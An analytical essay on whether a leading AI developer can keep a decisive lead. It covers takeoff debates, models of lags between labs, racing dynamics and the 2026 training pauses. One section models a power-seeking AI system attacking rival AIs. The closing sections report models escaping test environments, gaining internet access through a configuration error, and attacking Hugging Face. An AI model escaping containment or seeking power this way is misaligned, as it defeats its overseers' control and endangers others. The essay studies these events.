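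Outsiders occasionally get a glimpse of an unreleased model. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reported on 7 November 2026 that a research system had used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 two days later. If that was the model used, the public was only a little behind, but if it was a later one, the gap could be months.

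The effect of a pause depends on what the developer stops, which a table of release dates doesn't show. If it shelves a finished model, its internal capability stays ahead while the public sees nothing new. If it stops training, as some developers did for part of 2026, its internal progress also slows and rivals have time to catch up.

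## Arguments about whether a leading AI project keeps its lead

A lead of a few months, like those of recent years, could be trivial or enormous, depending on how fast AI is improving at the time. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom therefore compares the first project's lead over the second with the length of the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. If the lead is six months and the transition takes six weeks, the first project will finish months before the second begins. If the transition takes ten years, the two projects will go through nearly all of it at the same time, probably alongside many others.

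The first project may win decisively even if a second project's transition to superintelligence overlaps with its own. KatjaGrace explains in her summary of Bostrom's chapter that progress may speed up along the way, so a project that starts only slightly later could still be far weaker when the leader reaches superintelligence. Bostrom also considers how quickly ideas spread, how easy it is to stay ahead, and whether a government would regulate the leader or confiscate its gains. He thinks governments may want to take control of a leading project if they see what is coming, but could easily miss a small project that had been secret from the start.

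Bostrom's "crossover" is the point after which an AI system contributes most of its own improvement. Katja Grace points out that before the crossover, most of the system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A leader approaching the crossover would then face rivals who were also speeding up.

### Why small groups are usually overtaken

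In a short reply to Bostrom that appeared alongside the summary, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies rarely let a small group stay far ahead of everyone else. Even with better technology, a small group usually does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, so the others overtake it. It also has a strong reason to sell or lease the technology, which is worth more when more people use it. Countries at war may keep a technology from their enemies, but they share it with allies, until at most a handful of coalitions remain.

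Anyone who expects AI to give one project lasting control therefore has to explain why AI is unusual. Christiano thought the main possible reason was an abrupt jump in productivity. He estimated that a team with a \$1 billion budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then it would produce only \$10 trillion a year, about an eighth of world output in 2014. A project that spent \$100 billion would need only a hundredfold increase to produce the same amount.

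A reader objected that a project needn't outproduce the world if it can defeat a few armies, or steal faster than the world economy grows. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war, so a government was more likely to seize a rich AI company's assets than the company was to seize everybody else's. He accepted that a sudden change in what resources are worth could have the same effect as a jump in productivity. If AI research capacity abruptly became most of what mattered, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He thought this fairly unlikely because the change would have to be fast and unexpected, and clearer communication would make such a surprise less likely.

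Selling a technology also spreads control of it. KatjaGrace notes that one company's AI systems could together be far more capable than humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because different customers would use them for different purposes. This argument applies well to a company that sells its best system, but less well to one that keeps it for its own research.

### A few large insights or many small ones

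Christiano's argument assumes that no small group finds something that makes everyone else's work irrelevant. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a small team might find a few deep insights into how intelligence works and build a system that improved itself until it far surpassed everyone else. He pointed to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain led to science and cities. Hanson expected powerful AI to need a huge number of smaller insights, tools and pieces of knowledge. He thought no team could assemble these alone, and that teams would buy or copy them from each other. KatjaGrace quotes Hanson, who had worked in AI research for nine years, as saying "I never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference".

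The size of the insights needed affects the lag between teams even if they don't copy each other. Suppose that two equally good teams each need two years on average to finish the job. If the job is a single insight, and a team that hasn't found it yet is equally likely to do so on any day, the average gap between the teams is two years. If the job is a hundred smaller insights, found one after another in the same way, good and bad luck largely cancel out and the average gap is under three months. Sharing insights would shorten the gap further.

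Yudkowsky later counted AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in 2017, as evidence for his side. It was simpler than its predecessors and learned only by playing against itself, but within three days it won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Hanson replied that a big improvement at one narrow task is weak evidence about systems that do many different things. AI research has examples for both sides. Image captioning came mostly from combining parts that everyone already had, whereas the basic method of diffusion models was a single published idea that most researchers neglected for five years.

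Christiano has since added that large, easy insights become rarer as more people look for them. The Wright brothers could get ahead with a small workshop partly because early aeroplanes were worth so little that few others were trying. AI research is now one of the most crowded and best-funded fields, which favours Hanson's view. But more researchers make such insights rarer only if they look in different places, and competitors who all scale up much the same method could miss the same insight.

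### Public ideas and hoarded ideas

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2019 essay for AI Impacts starts from Christiano's own picture of the future, something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argued that even in that world there was at least a 30% chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

He first estimated how long a lead would have to be. He thought that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress were 10 times as fast, 3 years would bring as much change as 30 did, and if it were 100 times as fast, 0.3 years would be enough. He concluded that a lead of between 0.3 and 3 years would probably suffice. This is only an analogy, and it treats knowledge and equipment as the same thing,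 when somebody still has to build the better ships and factories may not speed up as much as research does.

Kokotajlo then had to explain how one project could get that far ahead without discovering more than the rest of the world combined. In his model, each project publishes or hoards the ideas it finds, and can use all public ideas plus its own hoard. Suppose 100 projects each find 10 ideas a year, and 99 publish everything while one publishes nothing. Each year the secretive project gains 1,000 ideas and each of the others gains 990. After three years it is 30 ideas ahead of every other project, although together they have discovered 99 times as many. If having more ideas also makes research faster, the gap will widen further.

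Kokotajlo didn't expect leaks and spying to speed up 10 to 100 times along with research, since people and institutions would be much the same as now. He also didn't expect more pressure to sell, because investors already let AI companies go years without a profit. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he attributed this to whole economies being much leakier than a single project.

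In early 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew the central argument, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in calendar time. To convert one into the other, divide the leader's advantage in ideas by the speed at which the follower gains them:

$$\text{lead in years}=\frac{\text{leader's advantage in ideas}}{\text{ideas the follower gains per year}}.$$

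The secretive project's 30 ideas therefore give it a lead of only 11 days. If a leader is 300 ideas ahead and its follower gains 100 a year, the lead is three years. If everyone moves ten times as fast, the follower gains 1,000 a year, and the same 300 ideas give a lead of 0.3 years. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need to be 3,000 ideas ahead.

Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If every project relies entirely on its own ideas, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from public ideas, which he compares to a strong wind behind both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks.

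Suppose the leader starts 300 ideas ahead and now gains 1,000 a year, of which 900 are public and 100 are its own. The follower gains the same 900 and finds another 80 for itself. After three years the lead has grown from 300 ideas to 360, but the follower gains 360 ideas in a little over four months.

Kokotajlo still believes that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be decisive in a fast enough world, and that leads of this length are reasonably common today. But the original argument still fails, because faster progress shortens both the lead the project has and the lead it needs. A reader suggested making power depend on the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo agreed that this might make a better model. In this example, thirty years of progress at the old speed is 3,000 ideas. A hoard of 300 ideas is a tenth of that, even if progress becomes 10 or 100 times faster.

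The leader could make up the difference if a large enough share of all progress happened inside it. Kokotajlo thinks 30% of the strategically relevant research would probably be enough, if one corporation had that share at the start of a transition lasting several years. If, in the example, 700 of the leader's 1,000 new ideas each year are public and 300 are its own, while the follower still finds 80, then after three years the leader is 960 ideas ahead, which the follower needs about 15 months to gain. That is a much longer lead than before, but at this rate the leader would take about twelve years to get 3,000 ideas ahead. So 30% is enough within a few years only if the leader's extra ideas also make its research much faster, or if it can take control with a smaller advantage. Kokotajlo also has the second possibility in mind, and imagines a company capturing a government through lobbying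 and activism rather than fighting it.

Another reader argued that hoarding gets easier if leaks and spying speed up less than research does. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but wasn't sure it would help enough.

### How a short lead can become a large one

If AI systems do the research, a leader's extra ideas may well make its research faster. When capability doubles every six months, a company that is three months ahead has about 1.4 times its rival's capability. When capability doubles every month, the same lead gives it eight times its rival's capability. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, this ratio keeps growing even though the lead stays at three months.

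Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines under what conditions automating AI research would accelerate progress in AI software. It assumes that AI can do all the work of improving AI software and that the number of chips then stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further, but improvements also get harder to find.

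Suppose an AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the one after that needs four and a half, four researchers finish it in just over a month, so progress speeds up. But if the second doubling needs six papers and the third needs eighteen, they take three months and four and a half months, so progress slows down. The feedback condition is that each doubling must need less than twice as much research as the last.

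Let $r$ be the number of times software doubles whenever the total research ever done on it doubles. Each doubling then takes

$$2^{1/r-1}$$

times as long as the one before. If $r$ is 0.7, each takes 35% longer. If $r$ is 1, they all take the same time, and if $r$ is 3, each takes 37% less. The feedback condition is the same as $r$ being greater than 1.

The next table uses the example in which progress speeds up. The follower has as many chips as the leader and starts three months later.

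| Months since the leader started | Leader's doublings | Follower's doublings | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2 | 0 | 4 times |
| 5.5 | 4 | 1 | 8 times |
| 7.4 | 9 | 2 | 128 times |

The follower is three months behind throughout. In the example where progress slows down, the leader is never more than one doubling ahead. (The first example would reach infinite efficiency after eight months, so physical limits must end it at some point. Nobody knows how far off they are.)

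These figures count the AI researchers each project can run, not its military or economic power. They also assume that the follower has no more chips than the leader and learns nothing from it. In this example, a rival that started three months late with four times as many chips would finish each doubling in a quarter of the time, and its software would overtake the leader's just over a month after the rival started. If somebody leaked the leader's software, the follower could run it at once and skip most of the doublings.

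It is uncertain whether $r$ is above 1. Forethought uses estimates by Epoch AI, which compared efficiency gains with growth in the number of researchers in each field. The central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. For computer chess it was 0.8, and for linear programming, a standard optimisation problem, it was 1.1. These figures leave out some kinds of improvement, such as new capabilities, so Forethought raises the range for AI software to between 1 and 4.

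However, researchers made those past gains while their computing power was growing quickly, and many of the gains may have depended on larger experiments. Forethought lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 to account for a fixed number of chips. The dividing line is well inside that range, so a modest error in either adjustment could reverse the answer. Training a new model can also take months, which would delay the feedback, but developers could use some of each gain to shorten training. For example, a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency could let them train a model ten times as demanding in a third of the time.

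The public evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the matter. METR's survey in August found no clear acceleration in public work on algorithms, and the best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. Neither finding is a sign of runaway feedback, but $r$ could still be 1 or higher. People still direct the research, so the loop isn't closed, and the gains could be large without yet feeding back strongly. Developers might also have undisclosed improvements.

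To estimate $r$, outsiders would need to know how much a company's software had improved over several years, how much human and AI research had gone into it, and how much computing power its experiments used. They would need the last figure to separate the effect of more research from that of more chips. Knowing that AI writes most of the company's code wouldn't be enough. Partly for this reason, Forethought recommends that companies measure their software progress and report it to trusted outsiders.

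### When economic feedback widens a lead

A lead could also grow because the leader becomes richer. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models two competing countries or blocs. One side has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback makes its lead grow by itself and nothing the other side can realistically do will restore the balance in time to matter.

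Sytsma tracks the gap in the quality of the two sides' AI, $x$, and the gap in how widely their economies use it, $z$, both on a logarithmic scale. Once the initial head start is over, and as long as there are enough chips, the gaps change each year according to

$$\dot x=\lambda_x x+\beta z,\qquad \dot z=\rho x+\lambda_z z.$$

The two $\lambda$s are usually negative and represent everything that helps a follower catch up, such as the spread of ideas. $\beta$ is how much wider use improves the technology, for example by providing experience to learn from, and $\rho$ is how much better technology widens its use. If both $\lambda$s are negative, the lead grows only when

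$$\beta\rho>\lambda_x\lambda_z.$$

Suppose both $\lambda$s are −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows. A leader can therefore pull away even if ideas spread and AI doesn't speed up AI research.

A shortage of chips limits how widely the leader can use its AI, which slows this process. But if the leader spends enough of its extra income on chips and data centres, it can ease its shortage faster than the follower can, and the shortage then helps it keep its lead.

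Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen parameters and head starts of 3 to 24 months. The lead faded in only about a fifth of them. In roughly half, the leader's income grew to at least a hundred times the follower's within 20 years.

These shares depend mostly on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the parameters. He drew $\lambda_x$ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so in five eighths of the simulations a technological lead reinforces itself by assumption, which in this model is always enough to make the lead grow. Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive $\lambda_x$. A lead can also grow in the model without AI improving AI, but such growth rarely produced an extreme gap.

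Sytsma drew $\beta$ and $\rho$ evenly from 0 to 1, and accepts that no historical evidence exists for either. With $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_z$ at typical negative values of −0.15 and −0.225, the lead grows for about 85% of the pairs of $\beta$ and $\rho$ in that range when chips are plentiful. Most of the simulations would therefore have diverged whatever the head start. He says the results describe how such a system behaves and are not forecasts, and they shouldn't be read as probabilities.

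Sytsma derives the upper limit for $\lambda_x$ from Forethought's estimate of how much automated research would speed up software, so the two studies are not independent. He assumes that only the leader has automated its research, that half of software progress counts towards the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the speed-up becomes a lasting difference between the blocs. This gives an extra growth rate of about 0.5 a year, which he uses as the upper limit. But in the equation, $\lambda_x$ multiplies a gap that is already on a logarithmic scale, so the difference in growth rates itself grows. If the leader's AI starts out twice as good, an extra growth rate of 0.5 makes it about 24 times as good after five years. With $\lambda_x$ at 0.5, it becomes about 4,600 times as good, even if wider use adds nothing.

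The model also keeps all the $\lambda$s constant for 20 years, whereas Forethought expects returns to research to fall eventually. At the fastest rate Sytsma allows, the spread of ideas alone takes a little over two years to halve a technological gap. That may be reasonable between hostile blocs, but it looks slow for companies that have typically matched one another's record scores within about three months. The comparison is rough, because matching an old record isn't the same as closing the current gap. Sytsma also notes that if followers catch up faster the further behind they are, the gap would level off at some large size instead of growing for ever.

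Longer head starts made extreme gaps more common. When investment responded quickly to profits, the gap reached a hundredfold in 46% of simulations with a 3-month head start and 62% of those with a 24-month head start. But the lead faded in about a fifth of simulations for both head starts. That follows from the equations, in which a larger initial lead makes every later gap larger but doesn't change whether the gap grows.

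Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower waits until the leader is five times as rich, then tries to restrict the leader's chips and slow its research. A medium-strength version of this policy prevented the hundredfold gap in 67.5% of cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 6% of cases with it. A follower deciding whether to wait therefore needs to know which kind of feedback is present, as well as how far behind it is.

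### Attacking before a rival can defend itself

An AI system that is only slightly ahead might not wait for its lead to grow. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider this in a draft on the "polarity problem", their term for whether one superintelligent AI system or several will shape the future. They imagine that the first powerful AI system to seek power for itself tries to disable every potential rival, and that the second tries to protect itself.

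Let $A$ be the time the first system needs to prepare and carry out an attack, $D$ the time the second needs to prepare a defence, and $L$ the second system's lag. The first system prevails if

$$A<L+D.$$

The length of the transition doesn't appear in this comparison, which seems to contradict Bostrom. It drops out because both systems are assumed to take equally long to become powerful, which adds the same number of months to each side. A faster transition could still favour the first system if it shortened the time needed for an attack without shortening the lag between the two systems.

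If the second system arrives 60 days after the first, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3, the first system wins easily. If the lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30, the second system has its defence ready on day 18 and survives. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn such figures into probabilities by giving each time a bell curve. In the second case, with a standard deviation of 3 days for the lag and the attack and 1 day for the defence, the first system has about a 0.3% chance of winning. The chance is this low only if the lag is known to within a few days. If the lag's standard deviation is 10 days, the chance rises to about 13%.

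The times needed for attack and defence are even harder to estimate. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research on computer security suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, because each side will probably find different flaws. Defenders may gain the advantage when both sides invest a lot, because they can find and fix most of the flaws an attacker might use. Computing power also affects the result indirectly, by shortening one or more of the times in the model. A follower with more chips might prepare its defence faster, but we can't use the model to estimate how much faster.

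Extra rivals make a successful attack harder, because the first system has to divide its resources among them and beat each one. The first system may also not know that it is first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a system that might be second has more reason to defend itself, since it could be destroyed while preparing an attack. Secrecy could therefore discourage an attack, even though it makes one harder for rivals to see coming.

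In the formula, defence cannot begin until the second system is powerful. In practice, governments and companies could start fixing flaws and isolating important computers much earlier, using people and weaker AI systems. In the example with a 60-day lag, the defence would be ready before the attack if the defenders started more than 57 days before their own system became powerful and weaker systems could do the job as quickly.

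## Forecasting when several organisations will reach advanced AI

A leading organisation that wants to stop and test its system, or to attack its rivals, needs to know how soon the second organisation will reach advanced AI. A forecaster can estimate this by quantifying the causes that affect all the organisations and the delays specific to each.

### A shared date plus private delays

Let $S$ be the date when the shared causes of advanced AI are in place, and let $D_i$ be the private delay of organisation $i$. Its arrival date is then

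$$T_i=S+D_i.$$

Suppose that three organisations are equally capable, and that $S$ has a standard deviation of four years, so there is about a two in three chance that it falls within four years of the central forecast. Each organisation then has a private delay averaging nine months. The delays are exponential, so an organisation that hasn't succeeded yet is as likely to succeed next month as it was in its first month of trying. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for advanced AI.

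With three organisations trying, the first success comes three months after $S$ on average, a third of the wait expected with only one. The remaining two take another 4.5 months on average to produce the second success, and the last organisation takes nine more. The four years of uncertainty in $S$ don't affect the expected 4.5-month gap between first and second, because $S$ is the same for every organisation and cancels out when we subtract one arrival date from another.

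Now suppose a forecaster gives each organisation its own bell curve, also with a standard deviation of four years, and treats the three dates as independent. The earliest date then falls on average 0.85 standard deviations, or about 3.4 years, before the middle one.

| | Shared date plus private delays | Independent dates |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gap from first to second | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
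| Expected gap from second to third | 9 months | 3.4 years |
| Chance that the second is more than a year behind | 7% | 80% |
| Delay to the first arrival if one organisation drops out | 1.5 months | 1.1 years |

The last row follows from the first. If one of three equal organisations drops out, there is a one in three chance that it would have been the first to reach advanced AI, in which case the first arrival is delayed until the second organisation gets there. Otherwise the date doesn't change, so the average delay is a third of the gap between first and second. Stopping a single developer would delay advanced AI by more than a year on average if the arrival dates were independent, but by only about six weeks if they depend mainly on shared causes.

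Reality is probably somewhere between these extremes. In the shared-date model the arrival dates have a correlation of about 0.97. For bell curves with a correlation of $\rho$, the expected gap is

$$3.4\sqrt{1-\rho}\ \text{years},$$

which is 2.4 years if $\rho$ is 0.5 and still slightly more than a year if it is 0.9. (At 0.97 the formula gives about seven months rather than 4.5, because exponential delays have a different shape.) So it isn't enough for developers to have a good deal in common. Nearly all of the uncertainty has to be about things that affect every one of them.

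The gap between organisations depends on how much their private delays differ, not on how long they are. If every organisation needed exactly five years, they would all arrive on the same day. The exact distribution of the delays matters less. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 18 months, the expected gap from first to second would again be 4.5 months, and losing one organisation would again delay the first arrival by 1.5 months, although the third organisation would arrive sooner.

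### Unequal rivals, secrecy and missing insights

Developers differ in computing power, and one with more can run more experiments at once, so its private delay should be shorter. Suppose that the average delays are 6, 9 and 18 months. The strongest organisation then has a 50% chance of arriving first, and the weakest has a 17% chance. The expected gap rises only slightly, to 5.1 months, but which organisation drops out now matters much more. Losing the strongest delays the first arrival by three months, while losing the weakest delays it by 18 days.

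Secrecy can lengthen the gap, because each developer has to find for itself methods that developers once published. If this raises the average private delay from 9 months to 18, the expected gap doubles from 4.5 months to 9. Imitation shortens the gap: if the others learn enough from the first success to double their chance of success each month, the 4.5-month gap falls to a little over 2 months.

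One group might also have an insight that the others lack. Suppose there is a 20% chance of this and it would add three years to the gap. The average gap would then rise from 4.5 months to almost a year, but the median would rise only from about three months to a little over four, so a forecaster who reports only one of these figures will mislead some readers. The chance of a gap longer than a year would rise from 7% to 26%, and this figure is more useful to a government deciding whether to plan for a long lead.

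If AI systems speed up research equally for all three organisations, so that each private delay is a third as long, the gap shrinks to six weeks. The exponential formula is poor at representing a speed-up that only the leader gets, because it assumes that an organisation that hasn't succeeded has made no progress. It also models only arrival at a single threshold, so it can't show how far ahead the leader gets afterwards.

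### What a success or a stall reveals

Suppose two forecasters both expect a typical organisation to reach advanced AI at the start of 2032, but the first one gets there at the start of 2029. The forecaster using the shared-date model infers that the shared causes are already in place, and expects a second organisation to succeed by mid-May 2029. The forecaster who treats the dates as independent infers only that one organisation was early, and expects the second to succeed in late 2031.

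If nobody has succeeded by the start of 2032, the shared-date forecaster concludes that $S$ is probably late and expects the first arrival at about the start of 2035. The forecaster who treats the dates as independent still counts three separate chances of success and expects one in spring 2033. A stall at all three organisations is also much more likely if they are waiting for the same thing, with a probability of about 45% in the shared-date model and 12.5% if the dates are independent. A stall at one organisation while its rivals keep improving is more likely to mean that it has a problem of its own.

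The length of the gap between the first and second arrivals can also help to decide between the models. A second arrival within three months has a probability of 49% in the shared-date model and 5% in the independent one. Someone who began with even odds should be about 90% confident in the shared-date model after seeing a second arrival that soon, but only about 8% confident if a year passes without a second arrival. Developers have recently taken a median of three months to match a record score, which is very close to the shared-date model's median. This supports short gaps but doesn't confirm the nine-month delay, because more than three developers were competing and some were imitating the leader.

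Clustering does not make $S$ itself more certain. It makes the first arrival date harder to predict, although it makes the second easier to predict once the first is known. In the shared-date model, the first arrival date has a standard deviation of about four years, compared with three if the dates are independent, because three independent attempts give more chances of an early success. If three companies all expect advanced AI in 2028, their forecasts are not three separate pieces of evidence for that date, because they may all be extrapolating the same trend.

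### Forecasts for particular organisations

*The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, gives forecasts for six well-funded new laboratories. FutureSearch counts a laboratory as having a frontier model when it reaches the top five on a recognised index. A laboratory that releases nothing can still qualify if credible reporting and independent experts establish that it has a model of that standard.

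| Laboratory and founder | Median date for a frontier model | 10th to 90th percentile | Median computing power, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (Ilya Sutskever) | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 | 0.29 GW |
| Reflection AI (Misha Laskin) | October 2031 | June 2028 to never | 0.12 GW |
| Thinking Machines (Mira Murati) | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 | 0.9 GW |
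| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | October 2036 | August 2029 to never | 0.16 GW |
| Discovery Loop (Jeff Dean) | January 2038 | June 2029 to never | 0.21 GW |
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | June 2039 | September 2030 to never | 0.03 GW |

These dates are late mainly because of a shortage of chips, money and experienced staff. OpenAI's Stargate project is heading towards ten gigawatts, about ten times the highest figure in the table. Reflection AI's first open-weight model, released in October 2026, scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, when ranking fifth required a score of 54.

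FutureSearch predicts that OpenAI or Anthropic will have built superintelligence before any of the six has "anything serious". Its medians don't quite establish this, because those for Safe Superintelligence and Reflection AI are 2031, and FutureSearch also mentions an earlier forecast of superhuman capabilities in about the same year. The prediction is more plausible if the leaders' own systems speed up their research, as FutureSearch expects.

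The standard for a place in the top five also keeps rising. A new laboratory could reach a fixed threshold for advanced AI a year after the leader and still never make the top five, because others had improved further by then. The table would then greatly overstate its lag at that threshold. The indexes may also measure Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs poorly, because both are pursuing methods other than today's language models.

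The six forecasts shouldn't be combined as if they were independent. Three of the laboratories each have at least a 10% chance of having a frontier model by the end of July 2028. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeds would be 27% or more. But if all three depend on the same thing, such as methods spreading faster than expected, that probability could be little higher than the chance for Safe Superintelligence alone.

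Laboratories like these would hardly change the forecast for the first arrival. If a fourth organisation with an average private delay of five years joins the three equal ones, it has about a 5% chance of arriving first and brings the expected first arrival forward by four days. It has a larger effect on how many organisations eventually have advanced AI.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, assumes much shorter lags among the established developers. It places other American companies three to nine months behind a fictional leader called OpenBrain, and the main Chinese developer about six months behind. In the story, the Chinese developer steals one of OpenBrain's models and is only two months behind by late 2027. These lags are similar to those Epoch AI has measured, but the scenario assumes them, so the match isn't separate evidence.

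The story has two endings, depending on whether OpenBrain slows down when its newest system appears to be working against it. In the ending where it does, the American government first shuts down the projects of its domestic rivals and sells OpenBrain most of their computing power. The scenario therefore lengthens OpenBrain's lead before having it slow down.

### Promises that depend on a lead

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this with commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But the commitment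 lapses if Anthropic no longer believes that it has "a significant lead". (The February version's working test for the most advanced capability was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.)

Anthropic would also delay if all its close competitors had strong safety measures and its own were weaker. Neither commitment covers the case where a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic argues that if it paused in that case, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose the ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives another reason for the change: the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger very costly measures or a pause.

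The commitment doesn't specify how many months make a lead significant. If the threshold is six months, the shared-date model gives a leader about a 26% chance of having such a lead when it arrives. The leader would also have trouble knowing whether it had one, because waiting wouldn't help it predict how much longer its lead would last. With exponential delays, a leader that has seen no rival for three months should still expect the next one in another 4.5 months. The company itself judges whether its lead is significant, so one that wanted to carry on would only need to doubt that it was.

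By July 2026, Anthropic had added a statement to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it would "strongly consider pausing" even where neither commitment applied, though it did not promise to do so. In June the company had also supported a general pause, but only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026).

### How the number of teams affects caution

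*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a narrow lead could push developers to take risks. In the model, $n$ teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of $c-s$ wins, so a team can get ahead by cutting precautions. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

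A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. If $e$ is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if $e$ is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the best team is ahead of the second by $\Delta$. The best team wins and chooses a safety level of

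$$s=\frac{\Delta}{e},$$

or complete safety if this is more than 1. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and win. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader can afford to be completely safe. Extra teams make such a lead less likely, because the average lead is $\mu/(n+1)$.

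The next table applies the formulas to an enmity of 0.5. By dropping all precautions, a team can gain as much as the whole gap between the best and worst possible teams when $\mu$ is 1, but only a fifth of that gap when $\mu$ is 5.

| What each team knows | Disaster risk, $\mu=1$, two teams | $\mu=1$, five teams | $\mu=5$, two teams | $\mu=5$, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
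| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and $\mu$ is large. In that case only weak teams cut precautions, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak. The table also shows, less expectedly, that the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. Learning that a rival is close gives a team a reason to cut corners.

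The percentages are useful only for comparing cases. The model assumes one race, no regulator and equal enmity between all teams. It also assumes that teams can't promise each other to be careful and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them and agreeing to take more precautions than each would choose alone. The shared-date model gives some reason to take these suggestions seriously, because the expected gap between first and second falls from 4.5 months with three equal organisations to just over two months with five.

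### What happened when developers paused

Developers slowed down several times in 2026, which gives a little evidence about what they lose by pausing. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face and to early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking skill.

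OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other flaws in an earlier review and said they had not verified the fixes for them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

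Both pauses followed incidents, and neither depended on having a lead. When OpenAI paused, Anthropic was close behind or ahead of it, depending on the measure.

Anthropic's slowdown was more deliberate. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) also reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones, and that Amodei said this wait could become longer.

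The shared-date model gives a rough idea of the risk in each case. Suppose a leader reaches a threshold and then stops completely while two equal rivals continue.

| Length of stop | Example | Chance that a rival catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | OpenAI's September pause | 8% |
| 14 days | Anthropic's wait before using a new model for research | 10% |
| 6 weeks | Anthropic's pretraining delay | 26% |
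| 4 months | Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude Mythos | 59% |

These figures overstate the risk, because none of the developers stopped completely. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller experiments during its six-week delay, and that Amodei expected these experiments to make up for part of the lost time. The 14-day wait also exempts safety research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. Even if AI went through six more generations after it starts improving itself, which he considers optimistic, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

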